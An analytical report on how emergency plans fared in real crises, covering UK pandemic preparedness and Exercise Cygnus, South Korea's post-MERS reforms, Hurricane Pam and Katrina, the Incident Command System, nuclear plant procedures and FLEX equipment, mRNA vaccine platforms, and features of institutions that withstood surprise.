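*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK's risk assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios, and COVID-19 fell between them. In the 2019 edition's influenza scenario, half the population became ill and 820,000 people died. Its scenario for an "emerging infectious disease", modelled on SARS, had 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Planners assumed that influenza would spread whatever they did and that basic contact tracing would control the other disease. Nobody planned for a new virus that would require contact tracing on the scale of an influenza pandemic.

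Several assumptions failed as a result:

- **The government could not stop the virus.** Under the national influenza strategy of 2011, planners expected half the population to fall ill and 2.5% of those to die. For the population of 2020 that means up to 837,500 deaths. The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.
- **Advice would be enough.** The strategy encouraged healthy people to carry on with normal life as far as possible and relied on voluntary compliance. On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.
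- **Any outbreak other than influenza would be small.** Public Health England expected to deal with a few hundred cases at most. England's new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely provided eight beds between them.
- **The response itself needed no economic plan.** George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said that it had made no plans for asking the whole population to stay at home for months.

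Officials had thought they could adapt the flu strategy to other respiratory diseases, an idea summed up in the phrase "Ready for flu, ready for anything". In the end, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy.

Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a lesser error than planning for the effects of a pandemic and not for preventing them. If he is right, the strategy would have failed even in an influenza pandemic. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, and he had been in office for 18 months without changing it. Still, the strategy's own figures support him. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, but thought it sensible also to have a plan for when containment fails. Pessimism about containment was more reasonable for influenza, which spreads from person to person faster than COVID-19 did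 in 2020 and so gives contact tracers less time.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, defended the reliance on a few scenarios. She said that her staff lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios, and that the system depended on identifying capabilities and adapting them quickly. A small planning office does have to work this way, but neither scenario included mass testing and tracing, the capability needed for COVID-19, so planners had no existing version to adapt.

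### What Exercise Cygnus could reveal

Cygnus could have exposed the gap. It ran for three days and involved more than 950 people, including ministers, civil servants, health officials and staff from six prisons. But its designers set it in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere and a vaccine was on order, so participants could only practise coping with the outbreak. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) acknowledges that the exercise was not designed to consider other pandemics or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

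Within those limits, the exercise worked. Public Health England judged that the command structures were a sound basis for a response, but that plans and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Others existed only as practices that staff remembered from the 2009 influenza pandemic, and that knowledge was disappearing as people left.

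The follow-up was slow. In February 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission, but the officials who took over the programme left this out of their work plan. Their board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. To prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, officials also paused work on the overall plan of operations, the first thing Cygnus had shown to be missing. The review written during the pandemic and published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as ongoing. In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that the government had "acted on each" of the lessons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Since both statements can be true, "acted on" seems to be a poor measure of readiness.

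### What Britain reused

Much of the useful work came from the parts of the influenza programme that depended least on influenza. The draft bill is the best example, though its role was limited. It supplied measures that planners had foreseen, such as relief for overstretched services, but they had not foreseen a lockdown. Ministers made the main English lockdown regulations under a general public health act of 1984 rather than the new Act, as Sinclair explains in an article for the Legal Action Group.

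After Cygnus, officials also widened three of the research contracts to cover other dangerous infectious diseases. They activated one of these for COVID-19, to run telephone surveys on how the public was receiving official messages. The ethics group's principles guided decisions about fair access to care. The prison service used its influenza planning in the first stages of the response.

The stockpile of protective equipment did both good and harm. It held about 400 million items. It and a smaller reserve for a no-deal exit from the European Union held two weeks' supply or less of most types, which could be handed out while buyers looked for more. But the stockpile had no gowns. According to BBC News' *Covid*, in June 2019 an advisory group had recommended adding gowns and visors. On 21 April 2020, central stocks of gowns came to 3% of a single day's estimated need.

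The stockpile is also the clearest case in the British evidence of a specific plan misleading the people who relied on it. Chemist+Druggist's *COVID-19* quotes the auditors' finding that in mid-March the government still expected the stockpiles to meet most of the need, and so concentrated on releasing them "rather than greatly increasing procurement". A country with no stockpile would have run out sooner but might also have started buying sooner.

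### South Korea after MERS

British officials had a better model available. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50, with 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, among them a plan to scale up testing, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing paper on South Korea. Hallett found that nobody assigned the actions. The health ministry never completed the briefing paper.

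South Korea's outbreak began in May 2015 with a traveller returning from the Middle East. The virus spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, and the public was angry.

The reforms that followed dealt with what had gone wrong. In 2015 the National Assembly amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act to let investigators trace contacts through phone locations, card payments and security cameras, and to require the government to publish where patients had been. In 2016 regulators gained a procedure for approving test kits quickly in an emergency. Hallett adds that the country built up spare beds for isolation, rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly.

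South Korea also kept practising. On 17 December 2019 its disease control agency held a table-top exercise in which a family fell ill with an unknown pneumonia after a trip to China. The participants worked out how to test for an unidentified coronavirus, according to a March 2020 Reuters report, *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*. The scenario was very close to what happened a few weeks later, partly by luck.

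South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. On 27 January, with four known cases, health officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, asked them for a test and promised rapid approval. They approved the first kit a week later. By mid-March, according to Reuters in *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), the country had tested more than 290,000 people and found over 8,000 infections. A large outbreak around a church in Daegu pushed daily new cases to 909 on 29 February, but two weeks later the count was below 100. The government did this without a national stay-at-home order.

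One rule inherited from MERS did mislead officials. It was to put every confirmed patient in hospital, which suited a deadly disease with 186 cases. In Daegu it filled the beds with people who were barely ill, while others waited at home and some of them died. At the start of March, about two weeks after the Daegu outbreak began, officials changed the rule and started moving mild cases to converted dormitories and training centres.

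It is hard to say how much of South Korea's success came from planning. The public had recently been through a frightening outbreak and may have been readier to wear masks and accept tracing. The country also scored in the top ten of the preparedness index. But the speed of testing does seem to have come from the reforms. Approving a test within a week of the meeting would have been very difficult without a legal route to approval and laboratories ready to use the kits. The tracing law, however, compromised patients' privacy, because officials published their movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them.

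### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, emergency officials from Louisiana and FEMA, the US emergency agency, spent five days in Baton Rouge working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. It had winds of 120 miles an hour, sent water over the levees that protect New Orleans and destroyed more than half a million buildings. More than a million people left their homes, and the planners estimated more than 60,000 deaths.

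Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005 and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. More than a million people left the region, and tens of thousands were stranded. The Hurricane Pam exercise had envisaged water going over the top of the levees, but not the collapse of floodwalls, and had predicted far more deaths than the actual toll of well over a thousand. But the Pam papers had correctly predicted that people without cars would need rescue, shelter and transport out of a flooded city.

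*Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), a US Senate committee report, provides much of the explanation. Pam never produced a finished plan. The participants drafted sections on rescue, shelter and medical care, but funding shortages delayed the follow-up workshops, and the January 2005 draft was still missing its transport arrangements. In April 2005 the state made its transport department responsible for evacuating people who could not drive. The department's head later told the committee's investigators that it had done nothing to fulfil this duty.

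Federal officials had a separate plan for catastrophes, which allowed them to send supplies and staff without waiting for a state to ask. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, never invoked it. His department thought it applied only to disasters that strike with little or no notice, and forecasters had been tracking Katrina for days. Officials therefore didn't use the plan that fitted best because of one detail in the scenario it described.

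They were also slow to recognise the event they had rehearsed. A FEMA official flew over the city on the day of landfall, saw the breach and reported it. That evening the head of the department's operations centre went home believing that the levees had held, partly because television had shown people drinking in the French Quarter, which is on higher ground. FEMA did not order buses for the stranded until early on 31 August. (The Coast Guard, whose local commanders could act without waiting for orders, did much better.)

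The scenario did help where planners had turned it into a plan people could carry out. Medical staff used the Pam exercise's design for staging areas where rescuers could bring patients. The evacuation by car was quick because the state had rewritten its scheme for using both sides of the motorways. The new scheme owed as much to traffic jams during the evacuation for Hurricane Ivan in September 2004 as to the exercise.

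### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations sometimes write "fantasy documents", which are plans for events so large or unfamiliar that nobody has the experience to know whether the plan would work. Their main use is to persuade regulators, the public and often the organisation itself that someone is in control. The planners tend to persuade themselves by likening the unfamiliar event to one they understand, so Clarke does not accuse them of lying. American officials, for example, planned for nuclear war as if it were a very large natural disaster.

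One of his cases is the oil industry's plan for a major spill in Alaska, which helped win permission for the tankers to sail. On paper, the companies could contain and recover much of the oil. But when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

An even purer example is the national contingency plan for SARS that British official risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated the health ministry had. Hallett asked for it, received only internal interim plans from health agencies, and is not satisfied that any UK-wide plan ever existed. The influenza strategy is a less clear example because it forecast hundreds of thousands of deaths, but it still reassured people. In its action plan of 3 March, the UK government (2020) called the country "well prepared", and BBC News' *How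 the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* recalls that a deputy chief medical officer described it as an "international exemplar". Hancock said that the structure set up after Cygnus had reassured him too. Hallett responds that officials should have asked what the country was prepared for.

Clarke's argument doesn't explain Hurricane Pam, which frightened the people who took part. Its failure was one of completion and command.

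Defenders of planning reply that the document is its least important product. Planning brings together people who will have to work together later, and having met helps them even if the scenario is wrong. Participants in the Cygnus exercise reported similar benefits. One said that collaboration between agencies "worked really well", and others said the exercise had shown organisations outside the health service that a pandemic was their problem too. Local responders also valued being in the same room.

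This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly what people said soon after an exercise, not how they performed in an emergency. The benefit is also limited to those who attend. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus, and the association representing local councils did not see the report until 2020. Relationships also fade as staff move on, as memories of 2009 did. Pam brought together about 50 organisations only 13 months before Katrina, yet federal and state officials still could not agree on who should send the buses.

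### When the plans transferred

Three cases chosen because they are famous cannot prove a rule, but the plans that worked have some features in common.

Officials could change some details late. British officials could replace influenza with coronavirus in a draft bill, and Korean regulators could use the same procedure to approve a test for any virus. The gowns missing from the stockpile were harder to add late, because by the time anyone knew they were needed, countries around the world were buying them.

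South Korea's preparation also served a step that most events of the kind require, since a government has to find cases of any new infectious disease. Britain had prepared for the later stages of one disease. A new UK government strategy replaced the 2011 document in March 2026, and its *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) moves towards the Korean approach. It calls for flexible capabilities that cover five routes of transmission, including air and insect bites, and reports that a recent national exercise, Pegasus, deliberately used a scenario unlike past pandemics.

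A plan for one scenario was useful in another only if the aim stayed the same. Once ministers decided to suppress COVID-19, a strategy for coping with mass illness was of little use to them, however flexible its details.

Somebody had also finished the preparations and had the authority to use them. South Korea passed its laws and equipped its laboratories before the next outbreak. The lessons from Alice, and many of those from Pam, were listed but not acted on, and an accurate scenario could not make up for that.

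Finally, the people in charge had to notice where the plan did not fit. About two weeks after the Daegu outbreak began to fill hospital beds, South Korea dropped its rule of sending every patient to hospital. In mid-March, officials in London were still counting on the influenza stockpile when they could have been placing orders.

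## What does general response capacity consist of, and does it work?

Making a government more effective is hard, but other forms of general capacity are easier to build. Emergency managers write plans around the tasks that most emergencies share, and fire services organise people in a structure that expands as an incident grows. Nuclear engineers and vaccine researchers have built narrower capabilities for particular kinds of event, but these still do not depend on knowing how an event will begin.

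Most of these have worked in real emergencies. The exception is the portable equipment at American nuclear plants, which seems never to have been used in the kind of disaster it is meant for. Failures have happened mainly because people had not worked together before or because nobody had tested the equipment properly.

### All-hazards planning

If a town wrote separate plans for floods, chemical spills and wildfires, the plans would largely repeat one another. In each case, the town must warn residents, move some of them, house and feed them, bring in supplies, inform the public and settle who is in charge. All-hazards planning means preparing for these common tasks once. FEMA's planning manual recommends a basic plan, annexes for shared functions such as evacuation, and others for the needs specific to each hazard.

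The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli gave the idea a theoretical basis by distinguishing the demands a hazard creates from those the response creates. Responders have to search rubble after an earthquake but not after a flood. In both cases, many organisations arrive at one place and have to communicate, divide the work and agree on a leader. If Quarantelli is right, rehearsing for a flood partly prepares them for an earthquake.

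The argument is weaker when it comes to what people should do. They should go to the basement in a tornado and upstairs in a flood, and after a release of toxic gas the best advice may be to stay indoors and shut the windows. The town can use the same sirens and telephone lists for all three, but someone has to know enough about the hazard to choose the message.

Some shared functions also depend on assumptions that don't hold in every emergency. American states lend each other staff and equipment after disasters, which works because a hurricane hits only a few of them. In April 2020, for the first time, all 50 states were under a federal major disaster declaration at once, and few had much to lend. Shelters normally put large numbers of people in one hall, but when Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in August 2020, the state put thousands of evacuees in hotel rooms to avoid spreading COVID-19.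 Louisiana already had people responsible for shelter who could change the method, which is probably as much as anyone can expect from a generic plan.

All-hazards planners start from what many emergencies have in common. The British misapplied this idea by starting from one emergency, influenza, and believing that a country ready for it was ready for anything.

### The Incident Command System

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. The fire services that came to help used different radio frequencies and different names for the same equipment, and had no agreed way of deciding who was in command. The federally funded programme FIRESCOPE developed the Incident Command System (ICS) in response. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* traces how ICS spread from wildfires to the fire service's other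 work, and then to all hazards and all responders through the National Incident Management System, the US government's standard for emergency response.

An incident commander has overall charge, and up to four section chiefs report to the commander:

- **Operations** does the work on the ground.
- **Planning** collects information and prepares for the next shift.
- **Logistics** finds people, equipment and food.
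- **Finance and administration** tracks costs and contracts.

Separate officers handle safety, public information and liaison with other organisations. The jobs have the same names and duties everywhere, so a logistics chief from Oregon can relieve one from California. If several organisations have legal authority over an incident, their leaders form a "unified command" and agree on one set of objectives.

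The first officer to arrive is the commander and does every job until there is too much to do, then hands jobs over one at a time. Under the "span of control" rule, each supervisor should direct between three and seven people or units, ideally five. A commander can direct five crews personally. To keep everyone directing no more than five others, a commander with 25 crews needs five supervisors, and one with 125 crews needs 25 supervisors, who report in groups of five to five more senior ones.

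In *The Incident Command System*, Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how a fire department used the system and found it more flexible than its organisation chart suggests. Officers added and removed positions as the fire changed, and people switched roles. A junior firefighter who knew most about a problem could make the decisions about it while everyone kept their formal rank. If the approach was failing, the commander could pull the crews back and start again with a new structure. Firefighters could also depart from standard procedures within limits they all understood. Bigley and Roberts conclude that a bureaucracy can be reliable in volatile conditions if it works in these ways.

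Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) are more sceptical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. They examined nine disasters involving federal urban search and rescue teams and found that ICS worked best when its users already belonged to one community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups or arrangements emerged during the response. Large disasters often lack all three conditions, because strangers arrive from many organisations and volunteers organise themselves. Buck and colleagues therefore doubt that the national policy of using ICS as a comprehensive principle of disaster management will succeed.

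The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Members of a fire department train together and fight fires every week, so Bigley and Roberts found flexibility in a setting that meets Buck and colleagues' conditions. The habits Bigley and Roberts describe come from the department as much as from the system. Another organisation could copy the job titles quickly but would need much longer to learn when a captain should defer to a junior colleague.

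Police forces in New Orleans were slow to start using unified command after Hurricane Katrina. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* reports that state and federal officials in the neighbouring state used it successfully. They worked in the same place, treated each other as equals and extended joint decisions down the chain of command. The comparison is rough because Mississippi did not have a large flooded city to evacuate, so organisation does not explain all of the difference. But ICS was available in both states, so having it on paper cannot explain why Mississippi used it sooner.

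The response to the 2001 attack on the Pentagon is a more favourable case. Arlington County's fire service took command within minutes and ran the response alongside the FBI and the military, both of which it had worked with before. Studies published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government include this case and describe ICS as a "hierarchical network", a single chain of command joining organisations that do not normally answer to one another.

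*The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that successive revisions simplified the system and allowed critical management functions to decline. If so, the record of the Californian original is only partial evidence that the version American agencies now use works. Researchers also disagree about whether large emergencies need a hierarchy. According to Groenendaal et al., one side wants to centralise authority over the various organisations temporarily, and the other prefers to decentralise decisions and coordinate them. ICS allows both, since crews make many of their own choices, but the balance depends on the commander.

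### Reactor procedures that start from symptoms

ICS tells responders how to organise but not what is wrong. In a nuclear control room, that can be the hardest thing to know.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. Another gauge led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that mechanical malfunctions had started the accident and human errors in the response had made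 it much worse.

The procedures of the time gave the operators little protection against such a mistake. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes the older approach as having a separate procedure for each single initiating event on a list. Operators had to work out which event they faced before they could open the matching procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was not working.

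After the accident, the industry wrote procedures that start from symptoms. Operators check whether the reactor is under control, whether the core is covered and cooled, and whether the containment building is intact. If one of these safety functions is impaired, they restore it before looking for the cause.

The stuck valve shows how this works. Water in this type of reactor is far hotter than 100 °C and stays liquid only because it is under great pressure. Operators can calculate how far it is from boiling:

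$$\Delta T = T_{\text{boil}}(p) - T_{\text{coolant}}$$

Here $T_{\text{boil}}(p)$ is the boiling point at the current pressure $p$, and $T_{\text{coolant}}$ is the temperature of the water. At 155 bar, a normal operating pressure, water boils at about 345 °C, so coolant at 305 °C has a margin of 40 degrees. If a leak lowers the pressure to 90 bar, the boiling point falls to about 303 °C and the same coolant starts to boil. Under a symptom-based procedure, operators run the emergency pumps whenever the margin disappears, so they don't need to know whether the water is leaving through a stuck valve or a cracked pipe.

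*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that this method may fail when different accidents produce similar symptoms, because operators may reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. For example, a leak of reactor coolant lowers the pressure, but so does a broken steam pipe, which cools the reactor too quickly and makes the water shrink. Pumping in cold water helps with the leak, but too much of it after a pipe break can put a dangerous strain on the reactor vessel. Some reactor designers therefore combined the two approaches. Operators follow the procedure for the particular event if they can identify it, while a colleague keeps checking the safety functions and interrupts if one deteriorates.

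Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show how many the new procedures have prevented. But Fukushima showed that the procedures depend on operators being able to read their instruments. The tsunami of March 2011 cut off power to some of the plant's control rooms, including the backup batteries. Without power, staff could not see the symptoms they were supposed to follow or run the pumps, and they had to connect car batteries to get readings.

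### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In March 2012 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ordered every reactor operator to prepare for an extended loss of power and cooling, whatever natural disaster caused it. The industry called its answer FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". In the first phase, staff rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. In the second, they connect portable generators and pumps stored at the site. In the third, more equipment arrives from outside. Two national centres can deliver it within 24 hours, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (*When the Hurricanes Came, Nuclear Plants and Operators Were Ready*).

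The idea came from preparations for an airliner crash. After the attacks of September 2001, nuclear plants bought equipment to deal with the fires and explosions a crash might cause. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response* explains that nobody could predict exactly what a crash would destroy. Adrian Heymer, one of the institute's directors, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that Fukushima had a different cause but the same effect. Planners could therefore reuse the work they had done to prepare for that effect.

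A storm in Iowa came close to testing the equipment. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) reconstructs the events at the Duane Arnold plant on 10 August 2020. At 12:35 a grid disturbance started both installed emergency generators. Fourteen minutes later the plant lost all outside power, because winds of more than 100 miles an hour had damaged all six supply lines. The reactor shut down and the generators took over. That evening, debris blocked a strainer in the water system that cooled one generator, and the operators bypassed it. They restored outside power to the plant's safety systems after about 25 hours.

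The storm slightly damaged the building that held the FLEX equipment, but the NRC found the equipment unharmed. Once the wind had passed, staff discussed moving it into position and decided not to. The installed generators kept running, so nobody needed the equipment.

The NRC nevertheless estimated how much FLEX had mattered as a reserve. Given the storm and the damage, its analysts estimated a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, that further failures would have damaged the reactor core with FLEX available. Without FLEX, the probability would have been 7.8 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 130, based on NRC figures. These estimates come from a model and depend on its assumptions. The main estimate treated portable equipment as three times as likely to fail as installed equipment. Assuming it was ten times as likely to fail increased the risk by 57%. Assuming instead that staff were five times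 as likely to make errors with the equipment increased the risk by 135%, so practice may matter at least as much as more reliable equipment.

There seems to be no public record of a US plant having to cool a reactor with FLEX equipment in an emergency. When Hurricane Ida cut off power to the Waterford plant in Louisiana in August 2021, the NRC reported that the installed diesel generators were running properly. Plants have, however, used FLEX equipment as a standby. When an emergency generator broke down at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in December 2016, the NRC let the plant keep operating for up to 21 days during repairs, instead of 10 (Lewis, 2016, *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*). The precautions included keeping a FLEX pump and three portable generators in reserve.

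Test results are less reassuring. NRC's *FLEX Equipment Design Control, Maintenance, and Testing* (2020) reports that when staff at the River Bend plant in Louisiana tried to run its five FLEX generators in autumn 2019, none worked properly without help from the supplier. Two of them, the main generator for charging the plant's batteries and its backup, could not have done their job. The supplier had fitted unsuitable new control panels, and the plant had been running the generators every three to six months instead of every two to four weeks, as the supplier recommended. Spare generators protect against random breakdowns, but the following April staff discovered a mistake that spares could not protect against, because all five generators had the wrong settings on their main circuit breakers.

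A July 2019 test at the Clinton plant in Illinois showed that one generator's connections were reversed. The generator would have run motors backwards and could have damaged the plant's own safety equipment. Plants buy ordinary commercial machines for FLEX, and at River Bend this meant that nobody thoroughly checked the engineering of the new panels. Cheap, adaptable equipment may be the right choice for an unpredictable disaster, but only if staff test it under the loads it will have to carry.

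Whether FLEX works also depends on some details of the disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility*, a critique from an American advocacy group, points out that a flood could stop workers from reaching the connections or submerge the equipment that a portable generator was meant to power.

The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, on the front line of the war with Russia, has needed backup power far more often. Ukraine added six mobile generators there after Fukushima, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts see tests of generators at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, and the plant later gained three more, but it has depended on its ordinary emergency generators. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the plant relied on backup diesel generators for the 28th time since the 2022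 invasion. Four started automatically, and staff later turned two off to save fuel. The plant had enough fuel for more than ten days. A generator works the same way whether a storm or a shell has cut the power line, but a war can also keep repair crews and fuel lorries away. The plant's six reactors are shut down, which makes them much easier to cool.

### Disease X and vaccine platforms

In February 2018 the WHO published a list of diseases that most urgently needed research. It named Ebola, Lassa fever, MERS, SARS and several others, and ended with "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by "a pathogen currently unknown to cause human disease". Nobody could write a detailed plan for Disease X, because its symptoms, origin and route of transmission were unknown. The WHO included it to encourage research useful against many infections.

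Vaccine platforms are the best-known product of such research. An mRNA vaccine contains strands of genetic code inside tiny droplets of fat. The code makes the body's cells produce a piece of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise the virus from that piece. To make a vaccine against a new virus, a manufacturer can change the code and keep the droplets, the factory and much of what it knows about safety.

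Vaccine developers still have to choose which piece of the virus to use. For coronaviruses, researchers had largely settled this before COVID-19, because they knew from SARS and MERS that the best target was the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. But the spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise its original shape. In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities published a way to hold the MERS spike in that shape by swapping two of its building blocks. The same change worked on the spike of the virus that causes COVID-19.

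| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome of the new coronavirus |
| 13 January 2020 | NIH and the company Moderna settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it |
| 27 July 2020 | Its main trial begins |
| 2 December 2020 | The UK authorises a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech |
| 18 December 2020 | The US authorises Moderna's vaccine |

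Designing the vaccine took three days. Almost all of the remaining eleven months was spent on manufacturing and trials, which were also unusually quick. Governments paid for production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages they normally complete one after another, and the virus was so common that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. Earlier research therefore explains the speed of the design much better than the speed of the whole programme.

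The Disease X label also seems to deserve little credit. The work on the MERS spike came out before the WHO's list, and the list named SARS and MERS separately from Disease X. COVID-19 was new, but the virus that causes it belongs to a family researchers had studied for years.

Having a platform did not guarantee a vaccine. The German company CureVac also used mRNA and the stabilised spike, but its vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial. The University of Queensland's vaccine used a different platform, which held the spike in shape with a fragment of an HIV protein. Its developers abandoned it in December 2020 because it made some volunteers test falsely positive for HIV. Knowing a virus's genetic code is not always enough either. Scientists had HIV's genetic code in 1985, but 35 years later there was still no licensed HIV vaccine. If Disease X had behaved like HIV, designing a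 vaccine in three days would have been of little use.

A vaccine platform prepares only for disease outbreaks, and it works best against viruses whose relatives scientists already understand. Within those limits, it is useful wherever the outbreak begins and whichever member of the virus family causes it. Post-quantum encryption standards are a similar preparation in computing, since they are meant to resist any attacker with a quantum computer.

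The platform also depended on other institutions to get vaccines to people. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Maintaining the capability requires continued funding, and in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

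## Which features of institutions held up under real surprise?

An institution holds up under surprise if it keeps working in circumstances it had not planned for, or quickly restores what it has lost. It can hold up even when the harm is terrible. New York's emergency managers lost their operations centre in the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, and had a new one within days.

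Accounts of institutions that held up under real surprise tend to credit five features: staff who can act without waiting for approval, spare capacity or substitutes, fast learning from shared data, readiness to drop the plan, and public trust. The evidence is strongest for fast learning, because a randomised trial measured the benefit. It is weakest for readiness to drop the plan, because reviewers usually decide afterwards whether dropping it was wise.

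### Authority to act without waiting for approval

Hurricane Katrina left about 60,000 people stranded on roofs and in flooded homes. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Coast Guard saved more than 33,500 people, rescuing 24,135 by boat and helicopter and evacuating 9,409 from hospitals. In all of 2004, it had saved nearly 5,500. The first rescue came about nine hours after landfall, and three hours later about 29 helicopters were working over New Orleans. Officials reported no accidents or casualties in 17 days of air and boat operations.

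Part of the explanation is legal. Much federal help depended on a formal decision, such as a presidential disaster declaration, and the homeland security secretary did not designate Katrina an "incident of national significance" until the day after landfall. The Coast Guard always has authority for search and rescue, so it did not need such a decision to begin.

The service also lets its staff act within their authority without waiting for orders, a principle it calls "on-scene initiative". A junior pilot flew to New Orleans to inspect environmental damage and found that rescue helicopter crews could not communicate with hospitals or landing sites. She abandoned the inspection and used her aircraft as a communications relay. Rescue swimmers departed from standard procedure and began to go down in pairs, so that one could decide whom to lift first while the other helped people into the helicopter.

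This freedom depended on a lot of preparation. Commanders had told their units in advance that their goals after a hurricane were to protect their own people and equipment, carry out their legal duties and reopen the waterways. The units practised their hurricane plans every year, and some of the plans were designed to work without communications. Before landfall they moved aircraft and ships out of the storm's path. Training was so uniform that a pilot from Florida, a co-pilot from Alabama and a rescue swimmer from Alaska could form a crew. GAO concedes that it may be difficult to identify precisely why the Coast Guard did so well, and this case does not show how much of that success came from initiative rather than from practice, equipment and standing legal authority.

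The surprise was also only partial. Rescue swimmers had to work among power lines and flying debris, which they rarely meet at sea, but the Coast Guard rescues people from water every day. An agency that gave untrained staff the same freedom might have done much worse.

The same rescue was also poorly coordinated. GAO's *Hurricane Katrina*, a companion report on the military response, found that helicopter pilots over New Orleans took tasks from at least two places, the Coast Guard's base at Belle Chasse and a National Guard task force at the Superdome. Neither could see all the aircraft over the city, and nobody knew which missions remained. The Air Force set up a joint centre in Florida to manage the search, but it opened six days after landfall and had no radar coverage of New Orleans. Aviation officials said the operation was less efficient than it could have been, though GAO doesn't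 estimate how many more people a coordinated search would have reached.

Army and National Guard commanders faced a similar problem. They train subordinates to carry on after losing contact with headquarters, and many did. Senior officers then struggled to find out which missions were finished and what new ones had come up.

People can act on their own initiative and still coordinate, at least when a joint structure is already in place. Before the storm, the Coast Guard and its partners had set up unified commands, as in the Incident Command System, to deal with oil spills. Federal, state, local and industry representatives made decisions together in these commands, and about 1,000 people worked to clean up some 8 million gallons of oil. For search and rescue, by contrast, two national plans had overlapping instructions that no one had reconciled.

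### Spare capacity and substitutes

New York created an Office of Emergency Management in 1996, partly because its police and fire departments coordinated badly. The office ran an emergency operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, where representatives of each agency could share information and agree on who would do what. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror*, some people had questioned putting the centre so close to a site terrorists had already bombed, and so high up that staff would struggle to reach it if the lifts failed. There was no backup site. On 11 September 2001 the staff had to leave, and the building collapsed late that afternoon.

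*Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster*, by the disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf (2003), reconstructs what happened next. Staff worked from temporary quarters, including the police academy, and within about three days moved into Pier 92, a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson River. City departments, other governments and private companies supplied what they needed.

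Kendra and Wachtendorf conclude that the organisation survived the loss of its facility. The staff knew one another and their roles, so they could resume their old working arrangements in a new room. New York had no duplicate centre ready, but it had people, equipment and space that could take the place of one.

A duplicate is quicker to bring into use than a substitute, but it is more likely to share the original's weaknesses. The generators at River Bend, for example, were misconfigured in the same way. The ship terminal, a substitute, had little in common with the office tower it replaced, which stood beside a known target.

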